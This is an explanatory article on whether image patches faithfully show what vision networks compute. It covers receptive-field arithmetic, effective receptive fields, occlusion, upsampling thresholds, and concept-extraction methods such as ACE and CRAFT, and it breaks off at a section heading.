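# Image patches that faithfully show what a vision network computes

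## What a patch shows and how it can mislead

A vision network is a program that learns from example images how to classify, describe or outline the contents of new ones. It stores what it learns as millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so researchers often explain a network by showing patches, which are small pieces of images that they say some part of the network responds to. For example, they might publish a row of bird beaks and call that part of the network a beak detector. This is a claim about what that part computes, and it can be wrong even when the patches look convincing.

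### How a network turns an image into numbers

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, passes this grid through a series of layers, each with its own set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, learned in training, that slides across the grid. At every location, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the local pattern matches the pattern in the weights. The grid of results for one filter is called its feature map, and each number in the map is the filter's activation at that location.

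The first layer of a small network in *Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training* (2017), for example, applies 64 filters, each 5 × 5 pixels and 3 colours deep, to a 32 × 32 pixel image, producing 64 feature maps of 32 × 32. The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks each map to 16 × 16 by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max-pooling. Filters in the next layer slide over these smaller maps rather than the pixels, so they respond to combinations of the simpler patterns that the first layer detects.

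Larger networks repeat the process many times. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, which trains on images of 224 × 224 pixels. Its maps shrink to 112 × 112, then 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7 (*Recurrence along Depth*, 2021). The last stage has 2,048 filters, so an image of 50,176 pixels ends as 49 cells with 2,048 activations each. To classify the image, the network averages each map over its 49 cells, which discards the locations.

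The newer design is the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images cut into squares. The network turns each square into a vector, called a token, and keeps one token per square from layer to layer. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image yields 196 tokens, far fewer than the 50,176 needed for one per pixel (*Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, 2023). An operation called self-attention, rather than a sliding filter, updates each token with information from all the others, however far apart their squares are. Some tokens don't correspond to a square. The version of the DINOv2 network that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Into the Rabbit Hull* keeps 261 tokens per image, five of which are for the image as a whole.

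Despite these differences, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, treat a token and the column of activations at one cell of a convolutional network as the same kind of object, a vector with a position. They also point out that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many recent studies therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 features, with eight active per token. Since a feature has an activation at every token, a researcher can draw these activations as a grid over the image, much like a feature map.

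### What researchers use patches for

One use of patches is to name a unit. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) documents a procedure in which a language model receives a caption of each patch and the unit's activation on it, scaled from 0 to 10, and proposes an explanation. One unit in a bird dataset scored 6 on a patch of blue and white sky, 6 on a green leaf, 5 on a grassy field and 3 on a bird's wing. Naming the unit from such a list means assuming that the sky, the leaf and the grass are what it responded to.

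Researchers also use patches to illustrate concepts, which are directions or groups in a network's activations that they want to present as a recognisable visual idea. For each unit, *NeuronEye* (2026) shows the most active patches from several images and masks out everything else. The masking makes the figure easy to read, but it also hides any surroundings that might have mattered.

Patches can also justify a decision. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing it with stored prototypes taken from training images, and it displays part of the new image beside the part of a training image that it supposedly matches. An error here is more serious than a bad label in a research paper, because a user may accept or reject the network's answer based on the match.

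### One active cell and many possible patches

Suppose a convolutional network receives a 224 × 224 photograph of a bird on a branch, and one filter in the last stage produces a 7 × 7 feature map. The cell in the third row and fifth column has a high activation, and the other 48 are close to zero. Which pixels should a researcher show?

The simplest method divides the photograph into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels and cuts out the one in the matching position (pixel rows 65 to 96, columns 129 to 160), which is about 2% of the image. A more common method is upsampling, which stretches the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does this with 7 × 7 concept maps from a ResNet. Upsampling turns a single high cell into a smooth bump about 64 pixels across, so the size of the patch depends on the threshold the researcher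 chooses.

Both answers use only the cell's position in the grid and ignore which pixels affected its activation. All the pixels that can affect it make up the cell's receptive field. Kim and colleagues note that in deep layers this often covers the entire image or more, so a patch showing all of it would be the whole photograph. The pixels with an appreciable influence, called the effective receptive field, are usually far fewer, but finding them for a given image takes extra computation. The same active cell can therefore reasonably be shown as a small square, a blob of adjustable size, the full image, or an irregular region that has yet to be computed.

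### Four faults

A patch is most plainly wrong when the researcher draws it in the wrong position or at the wrong size. In the bird example, the filter might have responded to the tip of the beak while the 32 × 32 square shows mostly cheek. *Keep the Faith* (2023) calls the patches that ProtoPNet displays misleading and rejects crops of the input as a way of showing prototypes.

A patch can also show exactly where an activation is but leave out what caused it, because the activation may depend on pixels outside the patch. This is called context dependence. Fel and colleagues found an example in DINOv2. For several object classes, including rabbits, one of the three most important concepts was active across the background but not on the object itself. Someone looking only at the concept's most active patches would think it detected grass or floor. But when the researchers masked the rabbit,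 the activation disappeared, so the concept depended on a rabbit elsewhere in the picture.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inspected the first 100 sparse autoencoder features at each layer of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They flagged features whose most active patches did not line up with the pixels that an attribution method identified as responsible for the activation. Such features were rare in the early layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. One of them, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, while the attribution method identified spilled pills as the cause. The 14% is rough because the researchers sorted the features by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective, but it suggests that most features, even in deep layers, are reasonably local.

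Another fault arises when researchers feed patches back into the network. To test how the network responds to a 32 × 32 square alone, they have to enlarge it sevenfold to fit the 224 × 224 input. A feather 4 pixels wide becomes 28 pixels wide, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) objects to this common practice because patterns of unfamiliar size and aspect ratio cannot be guaranteed to reveal what the network encodes for ordinary images. The enlarged square is an off-distribution input, so its activations may reveal little about the original photograph. A related study, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), found that standard networks process natural images very differently from images synthesised to excite a unit as strongly as possible. Enlarged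 crops are much less strange than these synthetic images, so the finding makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show how large the effect is for crops.

Readers can misread a patch even when it shows the right location. A patch of blue, finely barred feathers contains a colour, a texture and several edges, and the filter may respond to only one of them. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows one feature that encodes the presence of a pattern and another that encodes its density. Both are active on nearly identical regions of the same images, so no improvement in cropping would separate them.

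They also measured how well a feature's top examples explain it. For each of 1,000 features, an AI model (GPT-5.6-Terra) saw the most strongly activating images, with the active regions marked, and had to pick which of two new images would activate the feature more. Guessing would give 50%. On three datasets of bird species and car models, it scored between 61% and 67%, and adding images with low activation raised this to between 68% and 73%. The test was deliberately hard because the two images in each pair looked very similar but differed sharply in activation. The evaluator was an AI model, so the figures do not measure how often people misread a patch. Still, marking the active regions left much of what a feature responds to unclear.

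### Faithful and plausible patches

These problems are separate from whether a patch looks good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image patches. A patch is faithful if it shows the image content that produced the activation in question, and it can be plausible without being faithful.

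*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) raises the possibility that a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A patch of bare grass would faithfully show what such a network uses, but most viewers would take it for a mistake. Almost any viewer would be satisfied with a patch showing the cow's head, even though it would be unfaithful. A viewer who kept the head and rejected the grass would be discarding the only evidence that the network had learned the wrong thing.

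Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's judgements of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They extend the warning to labels that people provide in advance, which matters for patches because many evaluations check whether activations fall on the object a person would point to. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the share of top-activating tokens inside the labelled box of the matching concept was 92.7% for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. Patches cut at CLIP's most active tokens would usually look wrong to a viewer, but the score does not measure whether pixels inside the box caused the activations.

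Papers sometimes use "faithful" in a narrower sense than it suggests. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses "spatial faithfulness" to mean how close a concept's activation lies to the matching part of a bird's body. This helps catch a model that gets a concept right using an unexpected region, but it is measured against human anatomy labels, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is closer to plausibility. Meynen and colleagues base faithfulness on the extraction procedure, so a patch is faithful if it comes from activations that the network computed on images of the size and aspect ratio used in training. This guards against off-distribution inputs but not against the other problems on the list. The researcher can still put the patch in the wrong place, the activation can still depend on the surroundings, and the viewer can still pick out the wrong property.

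Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the heatmap of that name, notes that a fully faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which no one could take in at a glance. A patch always leaves something out, so the practical question is how much of the activation it accounts for.

Two tests are meant to measure how much the supposedly important pixels in an image affect an activation. The deletion test removes those pixels, most important first, and records how fast the activation falls. The insertion test adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred image and records how fast the activation rises. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests for class probabilities, and others have since applied them to single activations.

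Neither test needs a human judge, but both feed altered images to the network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion onto a black canvas starts far from it. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that if the pixels added to a plain background happen to form an oval, the network may wrongly classify the image as a balloon.

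## Finding the pixels behind one cell of a feature map

To draw a patch for one active cell, a researcher has to trace the cell back to pixels in the network's input, and often from there to the original photograph. Either step can go wrong. This section starts with the step between the input and the photograph, because an error there misplaces every patch, even if the researcher traces each cell to the input correctly.

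### From the photograph to the network's input

Suppose the picture of the bird on a branch was originally 4000 × 3000 pixels. A network with a 224 × 224 input can't take it at that size. A common method shrinks the photograph until its short side is 256 pixels, which makes it 341 × 256, and then cuts a 224 × 224 square from the middle. Finally, it normalises the square by subtracting a fixed average from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed measure of spread.

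After shrinking, one pixel covers about 12 × 12 pixels of the photograph, so a patch cut from the original file shows detail that the network never received. The 32 × 32 square that matches the active cell is 375 × 375 pixels in the photograph, so a viewer sees about 140,000 pixels where the network received 1,024. The viewer might make out the individual barbs of a feather and conclude that the filter detects barbs. Cropping also keeps only the central 57% of the photograph, and nothing outside it can have affected any activation.

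The result also depends on the resizing filter, the rule for turning each block of photograph pixels into one. The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, copies a single pixel from the block, while other rules take a weighted average. Suppose the bird's wing has fine bars that repeat every 12 photograph pixels. Averaging turns them into an almost even grey. Nearest neighbour picks one pixel every 11.7, so each pick lands slightly earlier in the pattern than the last, and the wing reaches the network with false bands that repeat about every 43 pixels. This effect is called aliasing. A network filter that responds to broad stripes could be highly active on this wing, even though a patch from the original file would show fine bars. Image libraries differ in their default rule, so researchers need to prepare the image with the same code that feeds the network.

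Normalisation does much less harm. It moves no pixels and is easy to undo, although a patch displayed without undoing it has strange colours.

The safest patch comes from the 224 × 224 input itself, enlarged so that its pixels appear as visible squares. It looks coarse because the input was coarse. If a researcher wants to mark the patch on the original photograph, the coordinates have to go back through the crop and the resizing:

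photograph column = (input column + columns cropped from the left) × (photograph width ÷ resized width)

The same formula works for rows. In this example, the crop removed 58 columns from the left and 16 rows from the top. The active cell's square runs from column 128 to 160 of the input, measured at its edges, which corresponds to columns 2182 to 2557 of the photograph. Forgetting the crop would shift the square 680 pixels too far left, nearly twice its width.

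### How large the receptive field is

The next step is to find which input pixels can affect the cell. These pixels make up the cell's receptive field. In a convolutional network, the receptive field depends only on how the layers are built, so a researcher can work it out without running the network. Each layer's kernel size k and stride s determine the field's size. The kernel size is the width of the filter, in cells of the previous map, and the stride is the number of cells the filter moves at each step.

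The calculation keeps track of two numbers from layer to layer. The spacing j is the distance between neighbouring cells, measured in input pixels, and r is the width of the receptive field. Both equal 1 at the input, and for layer l:

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

The formula for r follows from how a filter overlaps the previous map. A filter of width k covers k neighbouring cells. The first depends on r_(l−1) pixels, and each of the other k − 1 extends the range by one spacing.

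Finding the position takes one more number, the centre c of the receptive field of the first cell in the map, where the first pixel counts as 0. Many layers add a border of p cells, usually zeros, around the previous map so that the filter can slide over the edge. This border, called padding, shifts the centre:

c_l = c_(l−1) + ((k_l − 1)/2 − p_l) · j_(l−1)

Each further cell along the row has its centre another j pixels on.

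VGG16, a network from 2014, is a convenient example because its layers are regular. It has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and a padding of 1. Each block ends with 2 × 2 max-pooling at a stride of 2.

| Block | Receptive field after each convolution | After pooling | Spacing after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10, 14 | 16 | 4 |
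| 3 | 24, 32, 40 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 60, 76, 92 | 100 | 16 |
| 5 | 132, 164, 196 | 212 | 32 |

A 3 × 3 filter widens the receptive field by only 2 pixels in the first block but by 32 in the last, because the spacing has doubled four times by then. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived an equivalent formula that works backwards from the output. For VGG16, their software gives the same receptive field of 212 pixels and the same spacing of 32. They also list a combined padding of 90, so the first cell's receptive field begins 90 pixels outside the image.

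If the network in the bird example is VGG16, the receptive field of the cell in the third row and fifth column extends past the top and right edges of the input. The part inside the image measures 186 × 186 pixels, or 69% of the image. Receptive fields of cells near the border cover less of it. A corner cell depends on only 122 × 122 image pixels, and about two-thirds of its receptive field is padding, so its activation may partly be a response to the edge of the picture. Averaged over all 49 cells, the receptive field covers 52.5% of the image, which matches the figure for VGG16 in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023).

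ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of ResNet, has a much larger receptive field. It is 11 pixels wide after the first two layers, then 35, 99, 291 and 483 pixels wide after the four stages. The final figure again matches the one from Araujo and colleagues. It is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, and the receptive field of each of the 49 cells covers the whole image. The version in the torchvision library applies some of its strides at a later filter, which reduces the final width to 427 pixels by the same arithmetic.

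ResNet also has shortcuts that let information skip layers, so there are many routes from a pixel to a cell. If all the routes are centred on the same pixel, the widest one sets the size of the receptive field. Araujo and colleagues give a toy network whose routes have different centres, where one cell depends on six input values and its neighbour on five.

A patch of the right size can still be centred in the wrong place. In VGG16, the first cell's receptive field is centred at pixel 15.5, the middle of the first 32-pixel square. In ResNet-50, the published size and padding put the centre at pixel 2. The active cell's receptive field in the bird example would then be centred on row 66 and column 130, just inside the top left corner of the square that a simple grid assigns to the cell. That square is about 14 pixels too low and too far right, which is almost half its width and easily enough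 to show the bird's cheek instead of its beak.

This arithmetic has limited use for vision transformers, because self-attention gives every token access to the whole image. It is most informative for networks designed to have small receptive fields.

### The effective receptive field

Even when a cell's receptive field covers the whole image, some pixels in it matter more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence with gradients. The gradient of an activation with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. To get it for every pixel at once, they set the gradient to 1 at the central cell of the output and to 0 at all the others. They then ran backpropagation, the procedure that normally carries error signals backwards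 through a network during training, down to the input. The gradients depend on the image as well as the network, so the researchers averaged the results over many runs.

The influence was strongest in the centre and fell away roughly like a Gaussian, or bell curve, because central pixels have more paths to the cell. For example, if a row of pixels passes through four layers of filters that are three cells wide, with every weight equal to 1, the receptive field is nine pixels wide. The number of paths from each pixel to the cell is then 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1, so the middle pixel has 19 times the influence of a pixel at either end. In a two-dimensional image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the middle pixel has 361 times the influence of one in the corner.

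Adding layers brings this profile closer to a Gaussian, for the same reason that the sum of many dice rolls follows a bell curve. For n layers with kernel size k and a stride of 1, the profile's standard deviation is the square root of n(k² − 1)/12. With 3 × 3 filters, going from 4 layers to 16 doubles the standard deviation from 1.6 to 3.3 pixels, while the full receptive field grows from 9 pixels to 33. The effective receptive field grows with the square root of the depth, so it takes up a shrinking fraction of the full one.

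The mathematics covers simplified networks, mostly with uniform or random weights. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found growth close to the prediction (an exponent of 0.56 rather than 0.5) and near-Gaussian shapes even after they added the non-linear steps that real networks use. They also trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. Even after training, the effective field covered only about 7% of the theoretical area.

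This is good evidence that a typical activation depends on much less than the full receptive field, but it is weaker evidence about any particular patch. An average over many inputs is always centred on the cell, even if the decisive pixels in one photograph were off to one side. Gradients also measure the effect of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of removing a whole object. Han and colleagues traced the "Despair" feature in a transformer to spilled pills away from its most active patch, and the same could happen in a convolutional network with a large receptive field.

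### Measuring by occlusion and by pinging

Another way to measure influence is to cover part of the image and see whether the activation changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11 × 11 square of random pixels in a different position. The positions were 3 pixels apart, so neighbouring squares overlapped heavily. Running all the copies through the network gave a map of how much the activation changed when each spot was covered. They then centred each map on the location where the unit was most active and averaged the maps.

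In the first pooling layer, the measured region was 18 pixels wide, close to the theoretical width of 19. The gap widened with depth, to 37 out of 67 pixels after the second pooling layer and about 72 out of 195 after the last. The object network gave nearly identical figures. Occlusion and gradients are quite different methods, so it is reassuring that both show a central region much smaller than the full receptive field. However, both sets of measurements come from networks designed around a decade ago, and the exact widths may not apply to newer ones. Widths also varied between units in the same layer. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the standard deviation was 20 pixels, so a single box size for the whole layer would be too small for some units and too large for others.

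Occlusion can make the measured region too small when a pattern repeats. If a filter responds to barred feathers all over a wing, covering one small piece leaves plenty of others, so the activation may hardly fall. For drawing a patch, the maps of individual images are more useful than their average because they can show where the important pixels were in a particular photograph, such as at the tip of the beak.

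A cruder technique finds the full receptive field by trial and error. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) classify climate maps and satellite images. They locate the region behind a cell with what they call a brute-force "ping" method, taken from *This Looks Like That There* (Barnes, Barnes and colleagues, 2022). In its simplest form, the method changes one input pixel, runs the network again and records which cells of the feature map change. Repeating this for every pixel gives the receptive field of every cell.

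Pinging needs no formulas, and it works for any arrangement of layers, including ones whose padding the researcher has misunderstood. It also takes little compute for small inputs. The climate maps that Barnes and colleagues used have 17 × 105 grid points, so covering one would take 1,785 pings, compared with 50,176 for a 224 × 224 image. However, pinging treats a tiny change in activation the same as a large one, so it does not measure the effective receptive field. It can also miss pixels, because a ping that alters one of the smaller values in a max-pooling neighbourhood may have no effect on that image, even though the same pixel would matter on another. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the pings on several images or by calculating the ranges exactly. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* includes an algorithm that calculates, layer by layer, the block of input pixels that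 each cell depends on, for any architecture.

Barnes and colleagues also sensibly show the whole map with the colours muted outside the receptive field, rather than cropping to it, so that viewers can still see the surroundings.

### What upsampling assumes

Most published patches come from upsampling rather than any of these methods. A 7 × 7 map has only 49 values, so nearly all the values in the upsampled map come from interpolation. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* warns that the smooth result leads non-experts to believe that the importance of each pixel was estimated.

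Upsampling assumes that a cell's position in the grid matches its position in the image, and that the cell's influence fades out over about one cell's width in each direction. Neither assumption depends on the network, so the same 49 numbers would produce the same heatmap for VGG16 and ResNet-50, although their receptive fields are 212 and 483 pixels wide. In the paper's thought experiment, a network swaps the rows and columns of its feature map at some point. Upsampling would then draw the patch in the wrong part of the image, and nothing in the heatmap would reveal the mistake.

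Ordinary convolutional networks don't swap rows and columns, so in practice the assumption about position is only slightly wrong. The peak of the heatmap is in the right place for VGG16 and about 14 pixels off for ResNet-50. Some interpolation routines add a smaller error by lining up the centres of the corner cells with the corners of the image, which moves the peak in the bird example by about 5 pixels.

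The assumption about size is much less safe. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but doesn't use it when drawing the upsampled patches.

The threshold also affects the size of the region. If the researcher uses linear interpolation in the bird example and keeps everything above half the peak, the 64-pixel bump shrinks to a region 32 pixels across at its widest. Another common rule, which ProtoPNet follows, is to keep the highest 5% of pixels and draw a box around them. Here, that box is about 56 × 56 pixels. This rule keeps the same number of pixels whether the filter was strongly or barely active. If two distant cells have similarly high values, a single box around both can cover most of the image.

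### Three boxes for the same bird

The table compares the boxes for the active cell in the bird example. Each width covers only the part of the box inside the image.

| Box | Width in the network's input | Share of the input | Width in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching grid square | 32 pixels | 2% | 375 pixels |
| Upsampled map, highest 5% | 56 pixels | 6% | about 660 pixels |
| Full receptive field, VGG16 | 186 pixels | 69% | about 2,180 pixels |
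| Full receptive field, ResNet-50 | 224 pixels | 100% | about 2,630 pixels |

The grid square almost certainly leaves out pixels that mattered. It also gives the false impression that neighbouring cells depend on separate parts of the image, because their squares don't overlap. In VGG16, the receptive fields of two neighbouring cells share 180 of their 212 columns, so both cells depend on much the same part of the bird.

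The upsampled box is larger and may include the whole beak, but only because of the interpolation and the threshold. It is still narrower than the regions that Zhou and colleagues and Luo and colleagues measured in deep layers, which were roughly 70 and 150 pixels across. Both groups studied different networks from this one, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that upsampled boxes around a single cell tend to be too small.

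Only the full receptive field is guaranteed to include every pixel that affected the activation. But when it contains the bird, the branch and most of the sky, a viewer learns very little about what the filter responded to. Covering parts of an image and measuring the change, as Zhou and colleagues did, can show, though imperfectly, which pixels matter. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* therefore goes too far in treating the full receptive field as the only honest box, on the grounds that nobody can verify how responsibility is divided among the pixels inside. It recommends building networks with smaller receptive fields.

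The boxes depend on the photograph only through the activations. The same 7 × 7 map would give the same boxes whether the filter had responded to the beak, the branch behind it or the edge between the two. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to cover the beak in this photograph and see how the activation changes, or trace the activation back through the network.

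## Cutting out patches and feeding them back to the network

Covering the beak shows how much an activation depends on it. A researcher can also do the reverse by cutting out the beak, running only that patch through the network and recording the activations. This avoids the problem of large receptive fields, because an activation computed from a patch alone can't depend on pixels outside the patch. Many methods for discovering concepts cut pieces from images of one class, bring each piece to the network's input size, run it through the network and group the pieces that produce similar activations. Each group becomes a concept, and the researcher displays its pieces as patches.

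An enlarged or padded patch may be unlike the images the network was trained on. The concepts would then describe how the network reacts to cut-out patches and reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

### ACE: segments on a plain background

An earlier method, TCAV, could measure how much a concept such as "stripes" affects a network's answer, but only after someone had collected example images of stripes. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) automated this collection with a method called ACE, described in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE starts with a trained classifier and a set of images of one class.

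ACE first splits each image into segments, which are irregular regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which describes an interactive tool built on ACE, gives typical settings. The tool samples 50 images per class and splits each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of 7,250 segments per class. Large segments can hold a whole object, while small ones may hold only a texture.

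The network takes a rectangular input of a fixed size, so ACE cuts out the box around each segment, fills the rest of the box with an average colour and stretches the result to the input size. In a 224 × 224 image, the average segment at the finest setting has 627 pixels, about as many as a 25 × 25 square, so ACE has to enlarge it about ninefold in each direction.

ACE runs the stretched segments through the network and clusters those with similar activations in one layer. *ConceptExplainer* uses ten clusters by default. ACE then discards segments that are far from the rest of their cluster, as well as clusters that come from a single image. To score each remaining cluster, TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the cluster's segments from random images, and calculates how much the class score rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.

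Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that automatic segmentation produces some meaningless segments and others that mix several textures or objects. A person could pick out the good segments by hand, but this would bring back much of the work that ACE saves.

### CRAFT: square crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) kept the general method but replaced the irregular segments with square crops. CRAFT still has to enlarge the crops, but they fill the network's input, so it doesn't need a background colour, which the researchers suspected of distorting ACE's results.

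CRAFT uses the images that the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, because mistakes can show what the network relies on. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT linked the error to two concepts from the shovel class, "dirt" and "ski pants". "Ski pants" is a shovel concept because many shovel photographs show people clearing snow.

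For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each feature map over all its locations, so each crop yields one vector. These vectors form the rows of a matrix A, with a row for each of the n crops and a column for each of the p filters. CRAFT then looks for two smaller matrices, U (n × r) and W (p × r), with no negative entries, that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

where the double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. This technique is non-negative matrix factorisation, and r is the number of concepts. With 10,000 crops, 2,048 filters and 25 concepts, about 300,000 numbers replace 20 million.

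Each column of W is a concept, and the matching column of U gives how strongly each crop expresses it. A crop of a beak against the sky might be 0.8 times one concept plus 0.3 times another, whereas ACE must put it in a single cluster. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that have the highest values in that concept's column of U. For the class "chain saw", these crops included engines, saw blades, tree trunks and jeans.

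If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorise their activations again in an earlier layer. It measures a concept's importance by varying the concept's strength at random and recording how much the network's output varies. It can also locate a concept in a whole photograph with an attribution map, but the concepts and the patches that illustrate them come from crops.

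### What enlargement does to a patch

A common crop size is 64 × 64 pixels. Such a crop contains 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 input, or 8.2% of the area. To fill the input, the crop has to be enlarged 3.5 times in both width and height, so each of its pixels covers about 12 pixels of the new image.

The filters stay the same size, so they now cover much less of the bird. VGG16's 212-pixel receptive field, for example, covers 61 pixels of the original input. A filter that learned to respond to whole heads might cover little more than an eye.

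The enlarged crop also lacks fine detail. The finest stripes that a grid of pixels can hold repeat every 2 pixels, and enlargement makes them repeat every 7. Cutting the patch from the original photograph would avoid the blur, but it would give the network detail that was missing when it processed the whole picture. In the 4000 × 3000 photograph of the bird, the same patch measures 750 × 750 pixels. Even after shrinking to 224 × 224, it has more detail than the network received before, so the activations could depend on feather barbs that were missing from the earlier input.

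Changing the aspect ratio can do even more damage. If a segment of branch 160 pixels long and 20 pixels high is stretched to a 224-pixel square, its length grows 1.4 times and its height 11.2 times, so the thin branch becomes a thick slab. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, warn that this distortion can put upright and horizontal images of the same concept in different clusters. The researcher would then report two concepts where the network may have only one.

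Meynen and colleagues objected to resized patches on this basis. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, report that Vielhaben and colleagues designed an alternative method, MCD, partly to avoid the noise from resizing segments and filling in their backgrounds. They add that resizing discards relative scale, since an eye and an entire bird both fill the input. They also note that many background colours aren't neutral to a network. A network might therefore group segments by outline or by the amount of background around them.

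Enlarging patches could also create false groupings. An eye, a berry and a knot in the branch might all become soft dark blobs when enlarged ninefold. If the network gave these blobs similar activations, the researcher would report a "dark blob" concept, even if the network gave the three clearly different activations at their normal size. These errors are possible, but this argument doesn't show how often they happen. A direct check would compare the activations for an enlarged crop with those at the same location when the network processes the whole photograph.

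### Did the network train on such crops?

Defenders of enlarged crops point out that networks rarely train only on whole photographs. Training programs usually alter each image at random (augmentation). One common alteration cuts out a random rectangle and resizes it to the network's input size.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) rely on this defence in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They consider their patches to be within the range of the training images because all the networks in the study were trained with cropping. Their method, RSVC, compares two networks by testing whether the activations of one can predict the concepts of the other. It cuts evenly spaced patches from each image, enlarges them and factorises the activations as CRAFT does. In one example, the first network had a concept for a blue jay's tail that had no good match in the second,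 while both had a concept for background sky.

Fel and colleagues made a similar argument for CRAFT, citing the augmentations RandAugment, mixup and cutmix. These support the argument less than random cropping does, because none of them regularly enlarges a small piece of an image to fill the input. RandAugment applies distortions such as rotations and colour changes, mixup blends two images, and cutmix pastes a rectangle from one image into another without enlarging it.

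Random cropping during training produces crops as small as 64 × 64, but rarely. By default, the torchvision library picks a rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph, with sides in a ratio between 3:4 and 4:3. A 64 × 64 crop covers 8.2%, just above the lower limit. The library chooses the area evenly across the range, so only about one training crop in 46 covers less than 10% of the photograph. Over 90 passes through the training data, each photograph would be cropped that small about twice.

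The 8.2% figure is also correct only if the 224 × 224 input contains the whole photograph. In the bird example, the input contains only 57% of the photograph, so the 64 × 64 crop covers 4.7% of the photograph, well below the limit. The crop would have to be at least 84 × 84 pixels to exceed the limit.

The crops also differ in sharpness, because training programs normally crop the original file, whereas a researcher may crop an image that has already been shrunk. In a 500 × 375 pixel photograph, a square with 8% of the area is about 122 pixels wide, so the training program enlarges it 1.8 times. The researcher has to enlarge a 64-pixel crop 3.5 times, which makes it noticeably blurrier.

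The defence is still reasonable for large crops and a network with the right training, but it is much weaker for ACE. In the *ConceptExplainer* settings, the average large, medium and small segments cover 6.7%, 2% and 1.3% of the image. The boxes around them are larger, but for the medium and small segments a box would need at least four times the segment's area to reach 8% of the image. Random cropping also never surrounds a piece with a plain colour or stretches a long branch into a square.

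Networks trained in other ways need to be considered separately. For example, random enlarged crops would make little sense for the climate maps that Barnes and colleagues used, because each grid point represents a fixed place on Earth. In comparisons between networks, such as RSVC, if one network was trained on smaller crops than the other, a difference in how they handle enlarged patches could be mistaken for a difference in their concepts.

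Even a familiar crop may not produce the activation that the same pixels produced in the photograph. For example, DINOv2's background concept for rabbits disappeared when researchers masked the rabbit, so an enlarged crop of grass probably wouldn't activate it. Training on crops may even change how a network responds to them. A training crop usually keeps the label of its photograph, so the network has to learn to output "bird" for some crops that show only a branch.

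### Masking inside the network

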